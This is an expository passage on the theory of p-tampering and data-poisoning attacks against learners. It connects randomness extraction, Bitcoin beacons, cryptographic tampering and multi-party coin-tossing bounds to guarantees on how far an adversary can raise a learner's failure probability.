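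In the rare-example problem with p = 0.1, this rule keeps the probability of a common example at 0.873 or more, so the adversary could raise the share of rare examples from 3 percent to 12.7 percent. A fair bit has only two values, so a lower limit on one is also an upper limit on the other. She can change probabilities more in a block with many values, since she can raise a value that would appear once in a million draws without tampering to a probability just above p.

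The half-space weights 1 + p and 1 − p do not work for blocks. Suppose a block has a thousand equally likely values, one leading only to strings of weight 1 − p and the rest only to strings of weight 1 + p. That one value would keep only about (1 − p)/(1 + p) of its honest probability, which is less than the rule allows. This cannot happen with bits, because a value with the lowest possible weight makes up half of the average.

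Weighting each string by 1 if f = 1 and by 1 − p if f = 0 solves the problem. The average weight of all strings that continue a given prefix is then at most 1, and the average after adding any particular value to the prefix is at least 1 − p, so no value can lose more than a share p of its probability. The ideal attack on learners produces these same weights for a yes-or-no failure. At p = 0.1, they raise the average of a balanced function from 0.5 to 0.526, compared with 0.55 for bits.

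An adversary can defeat an extractor without destroying most of the randomness in the long blocks she controls, as she would by always inserting the same value. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody modified their resetting attack so that it uses only half of the adversary's opportunities. The modified attack multiplies the conditional probability of each value by a factor between 1 − p/2 and 1 + p/2, and still biases a balanced function by an amount proportional to p. Min-entropy, the usual measure of the remaining randomness, depends on the probability of the most likely value. A uniform block of 256 bits has a min-entropy of 256 bits. With p = 0.1, the attack makes the extractor fail even though every block still has at least 255.9 bits of min-entropy, given the blocks before it.

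### When the adversary can push in only some directions

The impossibility result depends on the adversary's freedom to favour whichever value she likes. *Deterministic Randomness Extraction from Generalized and Distributed Santha-Vazirani Sources* (Beigi, Etesami and Gohari, 2014) studies an adversary with less freedom. She has a fixed set of dice with the same faces but different probabilities, and she picks a die before each throw, knowing the earlier results. The ordinary Santha–Vazirani source is the case of two coins, one favouring heads and the other tails.

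Suppose the dice have three faces, A, B and C. The first die shows them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the second with 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8. The adversary can make A more or less common, but B and C are equally likely on both dice. Given enough throws, an extractor can ignore every A and output 1 if B appears before C, and 0 otherwise, which gives an almost perfectly fair bit. If the adversary also has a die with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, she can favour B over C, and no extractor works.

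Beigi and colleagues' theorem covers all sets of dice on which every face has a positive probability. Extraction is possible exactly when the mixtures of the dice do not fill a region of full dimension in the space of all distributions over the faces. For six-sided dice, this means that an extractor exists for any five dice but not, in general, for six. With five dice, we can always assign the six faces numbers that are not all zero but average zero on every die, because there are five equations and six unknowns. The running total of the numbers rolled is then a fair game whichever dice the adversary picks, and an extractor can produce its bit from the path of that total.

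By this criterion, no one can extract randomness from data altered by a p-tampering adversary, because she can raise the probability of any single value at the expense of all the others and so push the distribution in every direction. But the theorem assumes she has unlimited computing time, so it doesn't show whether a fast attack exists.

Some much weaker adversaries can also prevent the extraction of nearly fair bits. In *On the Impossibility of Extracting Classical Randomness Using a Quantum Computer*, Dodis and Renner consider an adversary who can only erase outcomes, leaving a visible blank. Erasure lowers each outcome's probability by at most a small fraction δ of its original value and never raises it, and the blank takes up the missing probability. Even then, no function can extract a nearly fair bit from the result.

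### Bitcoin as a source of public randomness

Bentov, Gabizon and Zuckerman (2016), in *Bitcoin Beacon*, ran into the same limit in a practical setting. They wanted a beacon, a source of random bits that nobody can predict and everyone can check. Its bits could set the constants in a cryptographic function, so that users need not trust the function's designers. SHA-256, a widely used function for computing digital fingerprints of data, contains 2,304 bits of such constants. Bitcoin's public ledger is a natural candidate because about every ten minutes, one of the computers competing to extend it (the miners) adds a new block of transactions, whose fingerprint is hard to predict.

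A miner with a share p of the total computing power finds the next block first with probability p. She can publish it, or discard it and let the honest miners supply a block she hasn't seen yet. This is p-resetting. Discarding a block forfeits its reward, so the model assumes she can afford unlimited losses.

The simplest beacon takes one bit from one block that everyone has agreed on in advance. An attacker who wants a 1 discards her block if it gives a 0, which raises the probability of a 1 from 1/2 to 1/2 + p/4. Computing the bit from thousands of blocks cannot remove her influence, because Bentov and colleagues' bound of p/12 holds for any number of blocks.

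They used a gentler version of the half-space source, with weights 1 + p/6 and 1 − p/6. The conditional probability of each value of a block then stays between 1 − p/2 and 1 + p/2 times its uniform probability, and an attacker can produce any distribution in this range by resetting alone. When she controls a block, she always discards a value whose probability is at the bottom of the range and always keeps one at the top. In between, her chance of keeping a value rises linearly with its probability. Overall she resets a block with probability p/2, and the fresh draws add the same amount of probability to every value.

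The later resetting attack on learners guarantees a shift of 0.0238 at p = 0.1, compared with 0.025 for the single-block beacon. Combining any number of blocks can therefore reduce the attacker's influence by at most 5 percent.

Bentov and colleagues found a defence against attackers who cannot keep losing money. If the attacker can influence only a few blocks, the majority of many bits is a good extractor. Among 10,001 fair bits, one value typically leads the other by about 100, so an attacker who controls ten bits seldom decides the result. By their bound, she can shift the probability of either result by at most 0.05. An attacker who always held a tenth of the computing power would control about a thousand bits and could nearly always decide the result.

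### Does the attacker's computing power matter?

Extraction may still be possible when a fast algorithm can generate the source, but only if that algorithm has no more computing power than the extractor, as Trevisan and Vadhan (2000) showed in *Extracting Randomness from Samplable Distributions*. *Multiplicative and Additive Extractors for Low Entropy Samplable Sources Under Reduced Assumptions* (2026) studies extractors with more computing power than the source's algorithm, for sources that circuits of a fixed polynomial size can generate. Its constructions rely on the unproven assumption that nondeterministic circuits need exponential size to solve some problems that are solvable in exponential time.

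This does not help against the known p-tampering attacks, because the attacker runs f herself and so has at least as much computing power as the extractor or learner. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody conjecture that a weaker attacker, who can neither run f nor draw fresh blocks from the source, could not achieve a bias proportional to p.

### Why encryption breaks and signatures can survive

Dodis and Renner recount that McInnes and Pinkas showed that encryption cannot be secure when its shared key comes from a Santha–Vazirani source, at least against attackers with unlimited computing power. Dodis and others extended this to almost every cryptographic task that involves privacy, and to attackers with limited computing power. These earlier results showed that harmful sources exist, and Austrin and colleagues showed that an efficient virus can create one while the computer is running.

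Austrin and colleagues' attack breaks encryption, commitment schemes (the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope) and zero-knowledge protocols, which prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that the virus succeeds with "probability p". In the journal version, they changed this to an advantage of order p, meaning that the attacker does better with the virus than without it by at least a constant multiple of p.

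To see how encryption fails, suppose that a computer encrypts either "yes" or "no". The virus can read the message but can't send it out. The attacker chooses in advance some property that about half of all possible ciphertexts have. The virus tampers with the random bits used for encryption to make this property more likely if the message is "yes" and less likely if it is "no". The attacker intercepts the ciphertext, checks the property and guesses accordingly. With p = 0.1, she can be right about 55 percent of the time, which breaks the encryption because a secure scheme must keep her advantage over a coin toss negligibly small.

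A signature scheme fails only if someone forges a signature. Without tampering, the probability of forgery is near zero, so it can grow by a large factor and still be tiny. Suppose a scheme uses N random bits to create its key and no randomness afterwards. Tampering can increase the probability of each bit value by a factor of at most 1 + p, so it can increase the probability of any set of weak keys by a factor of at most (1 + p)ᴺ. If p = 1/N, this factor is below 2.72, and a forger who would have succeeded with probability 2⁻⁸⁰ still succeeds with probability below 2⁻⁷⁸. If p stays at 0.1 while N grows, the factor grows exponentially, and the bound eventually becomes too weak to guarantee security.

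This agrees with a positive result from Austrin and colleagues. They proved that signature and identification schemes can withstand tampering if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist and p shrinks like one over some polynomial in the security parameter, which measures the strength of the scheme. Their result does not cover a constant p such as 0.1.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody point out that the length of the blocks also matters. If all the randomness for a signature key arrives as one block, the adversary controls that block with probability p and can then insert a key she knows is weak. The scheme therefore fails with probability at least p, however secure it is without tampering.

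Training examples are long blocks too, so a learner can be as vulnerable as a signature scheme whose key comes in a single block. A learner might fail whenever its training set contains one particular example, which has a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn. With 100 honest examples, it fails about once in 10,000 training sets. An adversary with p = 0.1 can insert that example whenever she has control, so the learner avoids failure only if she never gets control. The probability of that is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 30,000.

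The 2017 paper also extended the attacks on encryption, commitment and zero-knowledge to blocks of any length. The attacks work even if the block lengths become known only during the attack and the adversary's chance of controlling a block varies, as long as it never falls below p. Treating a long block as a series of separately tampered bits would have produced too little bias, because a 256-bit block that the adversary controls with probability 0.1 corresponds to bits controlled with a probability of only about 0.0004 each.

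Mahloujifar and Mahmoody also could not reuse the earlier bitwise algorithm, which flips an unpromising bit, because a block has no opposite. Their resetting attack instead makes a fresh draw, which is well defined for any distribution, including one over labelled emails, so the same algorithm could attack a learner.

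## What do coin-tossing protocols have to do with poisoned data?

The attacks described so far assume that the adversary gains control of each example independently, but training data often arrive in bundles. Suppose ten hospitals each send a thousand patient records, and an adversary breaks into one hospital chosen at random. Each record has a one-in-ten chance of falling under her control, but she controls either all of a hospital's records or none.

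The derivation of the ideal attack does not cover this case. Cryptographers had studied a similar problem since the 1980s, when they asked how several people can toss a coin together if some of them cheat. Their work led to an attack on learners that works on bundled data and also has a stronger guarantee when control is independent.

### Tossing a coin over a shared channel

In a coin-tossing protocol, several parties send messages based on their own random choices, and a fixed rule turns all the messages into one bit. Kalai, Komargodski and Raz, in *A Lower Bound for Adaptively-Secure Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols*, trace the many-party version of the problem to a 1985 paper by Ben-Or and Linial.

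*Fault-Tolerant Leader Election and Collective Coin-Flipping in the Full Information Model* (Dodis, 2006) sets out the usual rules. Every party hears every message and has unlimited computing power, so encryption doesn't help. A single adversary directs all the cheaters, and in each round she hears the honest messages before sending her own. She never breaks the rules in a way that others could detect. For example, a cheater who has to send a random bit does send a bit, but it need not be random.

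In a simple protocol, each party sends one bit and the result is the parity of all the bits. A cheater who sends last can choose the result. Taking the majority is safer, but only against small groups of cheaters. With 101 parties, ten cheaters who always send 1 raise the chance of a majority of 1s from 50 percent to about 85 percent.

### A training run as a coin toss

Learning becomes coin tossing if the parties are data providers and each message is a training example. The bit is computed by training the learner on all the examples, and it is 1 if the bad event happens and 0 otherwise. For the rare-example learner, a hundred providers might each send one example. The bit is then 1 if none of them sends a rare one, which happens with probability μ ≈ 0.048.

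*A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip* (2020) credits Mahloujifar and Mahmoody with first noticing that an attack on such a coin-tossing protocol is also a poisoning attack. The protocol's adversary may not cheat detectably, and the poisoner may only use replacements in the support of D. Both rules limit the adversary to sending what an honest party could have sent.

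The designer of a coin-tossing protocol, however, can choose whichever protocol resists cheating best, while the designer of a learner also has to make it learn. A poisoner also wants to bias the bit towards one particular outcome, which is usually rare.

### How much can k cheaters gain?

Ben-Or and Linial proved a limit on what any protocol can achieve. If the bit is 1 with probability μ when all m parties are honest, then some group of k parties can raise that probability to at least

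μ^(1 − k/m).

An adversary who corrupts half of the parties, for instance, can raise the probability of an event from 1/100 to 1/10. Dodis gives a version by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Linial that covers protocols with any finite number of possible results, and the formula holds for each result separately.

The rare-example learner shows where the exponent comes from. Each of the hundred providers contributes a factor of 0.97 to the failure probability, and a provider who always sends a common example replaces that factor with 1. If ten providers do this, the failure probability is 0.97^90 = μ^0.9, or about 0.0645. The theorem extends this pattern to protocols whose parties have very unequal roles, because some group of ten must account for at least a tenth of the protection on a logarithmic scale.

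An adversary that controls half of the parties may still be unable to guarantee failure. Dodis reports a result by Saks: however the parties are split into two groups, either one group can force a 0 or the other can force a 1. When the providers of the rare-example learner are split into two groups of fifty, each group can force success by sending one rare example, but neither can force failure. An adversary with fifty providers only raises the probability of failure from 0.048 to 0.218, the square root of 0.048.

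Fair-coin protocols can come reasonably close to Ben-Or and Linial's limit. In *Coin-flipping games immune against linear-sized coalitions*, Alon and Naor (2002) proved that protocols exist in which no group containing a fraction c of the parties can influence the result with probability greater than a constant times c. *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* (2025) extends such limits to protocols that pick one of many possible results.

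Ben-Or and Linial's proof uses induction through the protocol and does not give a fast attack. The fast attack on learners developed from later work on two-party protocols.

### Two parties and the square root of two

*Coin Flipping with Constant Bias Implies One-Way Functions* (Haitner and Omri, 2014) studies two parties, A and B, who toss a fair coin by exchanging messages. At each of her turns, a cheater who wants a 1 picks a random continuation of the conversation from all those that end in a 1. She sends the first message of that continuation, then picks a new one at her next turn.

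If both parties cheat in this way, the result is always 1. Each conversation that ends in a 1 becomes twice as likely as in honest play, since the cheaters have removed the half of the probability that led to a 0. If only A cheats, such a conversation becomes a times as likely, and if only B cheats, b times as likely. The product of a and b is 2.

Since a × b = 2, the average of a and b is at least √2. This holds for every conversation that ends in a 1, and honest players reach those conversations with a total probability of 1/2. The average of A's and B's success rates is therefore at least √2/2, or about 0.707, so one of them must do at least that well. This equals Ben-Or and Linial's bound for one party out of two, which is 0.5^(1/2).

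Haitner and Omri wanted to show that secure coin tossing requires one-way functions. A cheater with limited computing power has trouble finding a continuation, because the other party's next message may depend on earlier random choices that he kept secret. She has to find choices that fit everything he has sent so far. If one-way functions did not exist, she could do this efficiently, and no protocol could keep a cheater's gain below about 0.207. *Coin Flipping of Any Constant Bias Implies One-Way Functions* (2021) later extended the conclusion to protocols that allow gains as large as 0.499.

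A poisoner does not face this difficulty, because the remaining examples are fresh draws from the source. If she can sample from the source, she can continue a training set from any point.

### Repeated rejection sampling

Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, adapted the two-party attack to any number of parties and to functions with values between 0 and 1. When the adversary controls place i, she does the following:

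1. She draws a candidate for place i and fills all the later places with random draws from the source, leaving the earlier examples as they are.
2. She evaluates f on the completed training set. The result is a number s between 0 and 1.
3. With probability s she puts the candidate in place i and discards the rest of the completion. Otherwise she returns to step 1 and draws everything again.

For a yes-or-no failure, s is either 0 or 1, so the adversary keeps drawing until she finds a completion that fails, then uses its first new example. This is Haitner and Omri's plan. Unlike in the fast 2017 attack, she repeats the test after each rejection.

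We can find the effect on place i as we did for the ideal attack. A particular candidate d passes the test with probability f̂ᵢ, the partial average with d in place. A random candidate passes with probability f̂ᵢ₋₁. Since the adversary repeats the process until something passes, the probability of d at a place she controls changes by a factor of

f̂ᵢ / f̂ᵢ₋₁.

Against the rare-example learner, a completed training set fails only if all its examples are common. The attacker therefore always accepts a common example, so repeated rejection sampling becomes the tailored attack without requiring her to know how the learner works. At the first place she needs an average of 21 completions, because only one in 21 fails. At the last place she needs about one, if no rare example has appeared. If a rare example has already arrived at a place she did not control, no completion can fail and further sampling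 is useless.

### Why bundled control does not weaken the guarantee

In what Mahloujifar and colleagues call generalized p-tampering, a random process picks the set T of places that the adversary controls. The only requirements are that the process ignores the content of the data and that each place has the same probability p of being in T, so control of one place may make control of another more or less likely. The adversary only needs to know whether she controls the current place.

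Their proof takes four steps:

1. Fix the set T. Repeated rejection sampling multiplies the probability of a training set S by the factor f̂ᵢ/f̂ᵢ₋₁ at each place in T and leaves it unchanged at the others. Multiplying these factors gives R(T), the total change for this choice of T.
2. Now let T vary. The overall change in the probability of S is the average of R(T), weighted by the probability of each T. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, this average is at least the weighted geometric mean, which is the product of R(T)^Pr(T) over all possible sets T.
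3. In that product, the ratio f̂ᵢ/f̂ᵢ₋₁ appears once for every set T that contains place i, each time with exponent Pr(T). The exponents add up to the probability that T contains i, which is p. The geometric mean is therefore the product of (f̂ᵢ/f̂ᵢ₋₁)^p over all n places. Neighbouring terms cancel as before, leaving (f(S)/μ)^p.
4. The attack thus makes every training set S at least (f(S)/μ)^p times as likely as before. Multiplying by f(S) and averaging over honest training sets shows that the new expected value of f is at least

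μ^(−p) · E(f^(1+p)).

For a yes-or-no failure, f^(1+p) equals f, whose average is μ, so the bound is μ^(1−p). If p = k/m, this is Ben-Or and Linial's formula. (A training set with f(S) = 0 adds nothing to the average, so it doesn't matter that some of its partial averages may be zero.)

The third step lets the proof work even when control is bundled. A geometric mean turns products into sums of exponents, and the sum for place i depends only on how often the adversary controls that place. The derivation of the ideal attack doesn't allow for bundled control, because it averages the controlled and uncontrolled cases at each place in turn, always with weights p and 1 − p. Those weights are wrong if the adversary controls a hospital's second record whenever she controls its first.

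The table shows the attack on the rare-example learner under three patterns of control. In each pattern, the adversary has a 10 percent chance of controlling each place.

| Places the adversary controls | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Exactly 10 of the 100, chosen at random | 0.0645 |
| Each place independently | 0.0648 |
| All 100 places with probability 0.1, otherwise none | 0.143 |

The guarantee is 0.0645 in every row. It is exact in the top row because all sets of ten places have the same effect on this learner, and a geometric mean equals an ordinary average when all the numbers are equal. The more the number of controlled places varies, the more the ordinary average exceeds the geometric mean.

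Two other restrictions no longer apply. The honest examples can depend on one another, as long as the adversary can sample the next example given the earlier ones. She can also treat a long block as a series of bits without weakening the attack, because she may now control all the bits of a block together, each bit still with probability p.

### Comparison with the ideal attack

For yes-or-no failures, the new guarantee, μ^(1−p), is never lower than the failure probability after the ideal attack, μ/(1 − p + p·μ). This follows from the same inequality, since the geometric mean of 1 and μ with weights 1 − p and p, which is μ^p, cannot exceed their arithmetic mean with the same weights, 1 − p + p·μ. The table gives the guarantee, followed in brackets by the ideal attack's result.

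| Failure probability without attack | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.016 (0.011) | 0.100 (0.020) | 0.631 (0.092) |
| 0.05 | 0.067 (0.055) | 0.224 (0.095) | 0.741 (0.345) |
| 0.50 | 0.536 (0.526) | 0.707 (0.667) | 0.933 (0.909) |

The difference is largest for rare failures. With p = 0.1, the ideal attack never makes a failure more than 1.11 times as likely, but repeated rejection sampling makes a one-in-a-million failure at least four times as likely. Rare failures still stay rare at moderate p. The attack is guaranteed to raise a 5 percent failure rate to 99 percent only if the adversary controls 99.7 percent of the examples. No general guarantee could be much better, because even the best possible attack on the rare-example learner barely exceeds this guarantee.

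When f takes values between 0 and 1, the gain again depends on the variance. It is at least

p·(1 + p)·Var(f) / (2·μ^p),

which is never less than half of p·Var(f). For the earlier learner whose error probability is 0.4 after half of the training sets and 0.6 after the rest, μ^(−p)·E(f^(1+p)) comes to 0.5011 at p = 0.1. The gain is again only about 0.001, so the new attack has no real advantage when the learner's own random choices cause most of its errors.

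### When to stop drawing

The polynomial-time version of the attack limits how many completions the adversary can draw. If she reaches the limit without accepting one, she inserts a fresh draw from the source. She is likely to reach the limit only where the partial average is very low.

Suppose that f is a yes-or-no failure and that, for some honest training sets, the partial average falls to a small value δ or below at some point. When it first does, the chance of a failure is at most δ, so the honest training sets that pass through such a point and still fail have a total probability of at most δ. Giving up on all of them lowers the guarantee by at most δ/μ^p, which is 0.0014 for μ = 0.048, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.001. At all other points, the chance of running out of tries shrinks exponentially as the limit on tries rises. But a higher limit takes more computation, because every try involves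 training and testing a model.

Haitner and Omri had to handle the same kind of low point, where few continuations end in a 1. Their method of finding continuations is reliable only on typical conversations, so they also had to handle conversations that cheating makes much more likely than honest play does. A poisoner who can sample from the source at any point avoids the second problem.

### Corrupting k of m data providers

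Mahloujifar and colleagues use generalized p-tampering to analyse what they call (k, p)-poisoning. In this model, m providers take turns sending examples, and each may have its own honest source. Before the process starts, the adversary chooses k providers to corrupt. Whenever a corrupted provider sends an example, the adversary may draw it from a distribution of her own, which can depend on all the earlier examples. This distribution must be within statistical distance p of the honest one, meaning that the probabilities the two give to any event differ by at most p. If p = 1, she fully controls the corrupted providers, as in the usual model of coin tossing.

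To attack, she picks k providers at random and tampers with each of their messages with probability p, using repeated rejection sampling. Each message in the whole process then falls under her control with probability p·k/m, since its sender is corrupt with probability k/m. These events are not independent, because messages from the same provider share the same sender, but the theorem allows that. The probability of any bad event rises from μ to at least

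μ^(1 − p·k/m),

less an error that she can make as small as she likes by using more running time.

This is an average over all choices of k providers, so at least one choice does this well or better. The adversary can achieve the average by choosing at random, and she can often do better by choosing deliberately. The formula ignores how much data each provider sends, so a hospital with a million records counts the same as a clinic with ten.

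Suppose that 100 providers each send one example to the rare-example learner, and that the adversary corrupts 10 of them with p = 0.5. She then controls each example with probability 0.05, or five of the hundred on average, and the failure probability rises from 0.048 to at least 0.048^0.95, or about 0.055.

Her attack uses much less freedom than the definition allows. Each corrupted provider still sends an untouched example half of the time, and that example may be rare. Rare examples make up just 3 percent of the source, so a provider who never sent one would be at a statistical distance of only 0.03 from an honest provider. The definition would allow ten such providers even with p = 0.03, and the failure probability would then be 0.0645. If all hundred providers behaved this way, the learner would always fail. A limit on statistical distance therefore offers little protection when the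 failure depends on something rare. Under p-tampering, every example keeps at least 1 − p times its honest probability, so the adversary cannot remove the rare ones altogether.

A 2018 preprint of the paper contains a larger bound for (k, p)-poisoning that cannot be right. According to two parts of its main theorem, the attack raises the failure probability from μ to at least μ + q·(1 − μ), where q = p·k/m. Suppose five providers each send a fair bit and the bad event happens only if all five bits are 1, so μ = 1/32. If the adversary corrupts all five with p = 0.1, the preprint's formula gives about 0.128. But a statistical distance of 0.1 lets her raise each bit's probability of being 1 only from 0.5 to 0.6, so no attack can exceed 0.6^5, or about 0.078. The error comes from a proof step that uses μ^(1−q) ≥ μ + q·(1 − μ), although the left side is never larger than the right. The 2019 version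 replaces the bound with μ^(1−q), which is about 0.044 in this example.

The same theorem covers federated learning, in which providers train on their own data and send only updates to a shared model. The messages the adversary tampers with are then these updates rather than training examples. She doesn't need to see the honest providers' data, because she can continue the process from the shared model's current state, but she must be able to sample from every provider's distribution, including the honest ones'. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem to give her too much power. They defend it by analogy with encryption, where cryptographers let an imagined attacker obtain the encryption of any message she likes, because a scheme that is secure against her is also secure against weaker attackers. The analogy supports the assumption as a standard for proving that a learner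 is safe, but it is a weaker reason to expect such an attack in practice, since a real intruder at one hospital may know little about the patients at the other nine.

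## How much can random tampering achieve at most?

The guarantee μ^(1−p) holds for every learner and every yes-or-no failure, so it can't exceed the failure rate that the best attack achieves against the most resistant learner. Other learners can be far easier to attack. Suppose two learners each train on 100 examples and fail 5 percent of the time without tampering. With p = 0.1, the best possible attack might raise that rate to 6.8 percent for one and 99.997 percent for the other.

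### A learner that nearly meets the guarantee

The learner that limits the adversary to 6.8 percent is a rare-example learner. Let a be the probability that the source produces a rare example. The adversary can exclude rare examples only from the positions she controls, so the best attack raises the failure probability from (1 − a)^n to (1 − (1 − p)·a)^n.

Now let the number of examples grow while μ stays fixed. Rare examples must then become rarer, with a close to ln(1/μ)/n, and the result of the best attack tends to

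e^(−(1−p)·ln(1/μ)) = μ^(1−p).

The table shows how quickly this happens for μ = 0.0476 and p = 0.1, where the guarantee is 0.0645.

| Training examples | Chance that an example is rare | Failure probability after the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.952 | 0.1428 |
| 10 | 0.263 | 0.0675 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.0648 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.0645 |

μ^(1−p) is therefore the largest guarantee that depends only on μ and p. A stronger guarantee would need a further assumption about the learner, the distribution or the size of the training set.

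The next table compares the general guarantees for p = 0.1 to the best attack on a rare-example learner with 100 examples. The last column gives an upper bound from the literature, which is slightly too low.

| Without attack | Ideal attack, μ/(1 − p + p·μ) | Guarantee, μ^(1−p) | Best attack, rare-example learner | Published upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0552 | 0.0675 | 0.0677 | 0.0650 |
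| 0.50 | 0.5263 | 0.5359 | 0.5360 | 0.5347 |

The guarantee is always at least as high as the ideal attack's result, and the two are equal only if μ is 0 or 1. So the ideal attack is never the best one when a yes-or-no failure is neither impossible nor certain.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody calculated in 2017 that an attacker can double a classifier's error rate δ if p = 1/(2(1 − δ)), which is just over one half when δ is small. Under the newer guarantee, p = 0.151 is enough to double an error rate of 1 percent. For a rare-example learner with that error rate and 100 examples, the best attack needs p = 0.148.

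### An upper bound that holds only for small p

The published upper bound also goes back to 2017. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody reported that for some balanced functions of blocks, even an adversary with unlimited computing power gains less than 0.7p. They measured this on a scale from −1 to 1, so the gain in probability is less than 0.35p. In 2018, Mahloujifar and colleagues quoted a general version for all p and μ, in which the gain for some functions is at most

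ln(1/μ)/(1 − μ) · p · Var(f).

For a yes-or-no failure, the variance is μ(1 − μ) and the gain is at most p·μ·ln(1/μ). At μ = 0.5, this limit is 0.347p, which explains the figure of 0.7p on the wider scale.

The bound cannot be right for all p, because it lies below a failure probability that an attacker can always reach. Expanding the guarantee in powers of p shows the discrepancy:

μ^(1−p) = μ + p·μ·ln(1/μ) + ½·p²·μ·ln²(1/μ) + …

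The bound consists of the first two terms, and all the omitted terms are positive. It is accurate when p·ln(1/μ) is small, but for yes-or-no failures it is too low for every p above zero. The statement about balanced functions holds for p up to about 0.028, and only because 0.7 is slightly more than ln 2. For large p, the 2018 paper's own ideal attack clearly exceeds the bound. At μ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the bound on the failure probability is 0.81, but the attack reaches 0.91.

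To first order, the formula still gives a fair measure of how far the ideal attack falls short of the best possible attack. When p is small, the ideal attack achieves 72 percent of the best possible gain against the most resistant learners at μ = 0.5, but only 32 percent at μ = 0.05 and 7 percent at μ = 0.000001.

### Why bits are easier to bias than blocks

Learners that read fair bits can't resist tampering as well as the rare-example learner does. Suppose that a failure occurs only if five fair bits are all 1, so μ = 1/32, or about 0.031. With p = 0.1, the adversary can make each bit 1 with probability 0.55, which raises the failure probability to 0.55^5, or about 0.050. The adversary is guaranteed only 0.044, and a rare-example learner with the same μ and many examples would keep the failure probability close to that.

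An adversary gains more from controlling a training example when the harmful value is less likely to occur without tampering. The protection each example provides can be measured by ln(1/q), where q is the probability of the harmful value without tampering. If failure requires a harmful value in every example, these amounts add up to ln(1/μ), where μ is the probability of failure without tampering. For a fair bit, an adversary with p = 0.1 raises q from 0.5 to 0.55 and removes 13.8 percent of the protection. When q is 0.97, she raises it to 0.973 and removes 10.1 percent. As q approaches 1, the loss approaches 10 percent, which is the p in the exponent of μ^(1−p).

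A learner's designer cannot get around this by building rare events out of several bits. Suppose a learner receives 110 fair bits in 22 groups of five and fails unless at least one group is all zeros. Without tampering, it fails with probability (31/32)^22, or 0.497. If the adversary controls each bit independently with probability 0.1, she can spoil a group of zeros by changing any one of its bits. The chance that a group is all zeros then falls from 0.031 to 0.45^5, or 0.018, and the failure probability rises to 0.664. If each group instead arrives as one block, which she controls with the same probability, the chance falls only to 0.028 and the failure probability rises to 0.534. She controls eleven bits on average in both cases, but she does more damage when they are scattered over many groups.

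The half-space source shows that an adversary with p = 0.1 can always reach 0.55 on balanced functions of fair bits. For blocks, the best possible guarantee is 0.536. When failures are rare, the older results for bits are weaker than the newer guarantee of μ^(1−p), where μ is the failure probability. According to Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, the guarantee for the greedy attack of Austrin and colleagues amounts to multiplying μ by 1 + p when μ is at most 1/2. In the five-bit example, this gives 0.034, while μ^(1−p) gives 0.044. At p = 0.1, the newer guarantee is better whenever μ is below about 0.39.

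### When the best attack far exceeds the guarantee

For example, a mail filter might label an ambiguous message as junk if more than half of its 1,000 training messages are junk. Junk and wanted mail are equally common at the source, so each training message is effectively a fair coin flip. If the ambiguous message is actually wanted, the filter mislabels it with probability 0.487, which is slightly less than one half because the filter labels the message correctly when there is a tie.

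An adversary with p = 0.1 can insert genuine junk mail in every position she controls. On average, 55 percent of the training messages are then junk, and the filter fails with probability 0.999. The guarantee in this case is only 0.524, and the ideal attack would reach 0.514.

The general attacks perform poorly here because a single message rarely decides a majority of 1,000. An adversary who uses repeated rejection sampling inserts junk at the first place she controls only 51 percent of the time, because a random training set that ends in failure has junk there only slightly more often than not. But she controls about a hundred places, and small pushes in the same direction add up. A greedy adversary takes full advantage of this by inserting the candidate with the highest partial average. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody used a greedy attack for yes-or-no events that estimates the averages from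 random completions. Their proof guarantees no more than the ideal attack's gain, but with accurate estimates the greedy attack would come close to 0.999 on this filter.

More data makes this filter easier to attack. An adversary who inserts junk at every opportunity adds p·n/2 junk messages on average, while the number of junk messages in untampered training sets has a standard deviation of √n/2. The attack therefore shifts the count by about p·√n standard deviations, or 3.2 for n = 1,000 and p = 0.1. The √n scale also appears in coin tossing, where, according to *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip*, Ben-Or and Linial proved that the majority of n parties' tosses can withstand roughly √n cheaters. For 1,000 parties that is about 32 cheaters, and an adversary with p = 0.1 controls about 100 parties. With p = 0.01 she controls about ten, and the filter's failure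 probability rises only to 0.61.

A simple argument limits what any attack can do. With probability (1 − p)^n, the adversary controls no place at all, and the learner then succeeds with its usual probability of 1 − μ. The failure probability can therefore never exceed

1 − (1 − p)^n · (1 − μ).

A learner that fails whenever its training set contains one particular example reaches this limit exactly, because the adversary needs to control only one place in the training set to insert that example. For n = 100, μ = 0.05 and p = 0.1, the limit is 0.99997. The rare-example learner is different because a single rare example outside the adversary's control is enough to prevent failure.

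### What the variance does and does not measure

The guarantee is useless when μ is negligible. With p = 0.1, a failure probability of 2⁻⁸⁰ becomes 2⁻⁷², which is 256 times as large but still of no practical concern. The guarantee is also useless when f is an expected loss that hardly varies with the training set.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody remark that any proof that randomness protects a learner from their attack must first bound the variance of the expected loss. Keeping the randomness secret does not help, because the attacker can run the learner with her own random choices to decide whether to keep a candidate example. Their attack needs only one such run per decision.

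The general guarantee is of little use when the variance is low, but other attacks may still work. The variance can be low because harmful training sets are extremely rare, as with the learner that fails if its training set contains a particular one-in-a-million example. With 100 training examples, the variance is only 0.0001, but an adversary who knows the example can make failure almost certain.

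The variance can also be low because the expected loss stays within a narrow range. The learner in the earlier example has an error probability of 0.4 after half of all training sets and 0.6 after the rest. At p = 0.1, the general attacks on its expected loss guarantee an increase of only about 0.001. An adversary can do better by instead targeting the event that the training set belongs to the worse half. She can recognise such a set by training the learner on it a few hundred times. By the guarantee for attacks on such events, she can raise the probability of this one from 0.5 to 0.536, which adds 0.2 × 0.036, or about 0.007, to the error. The narrow range still limits the damage, since no attack on the training data can push the error above 0.6.

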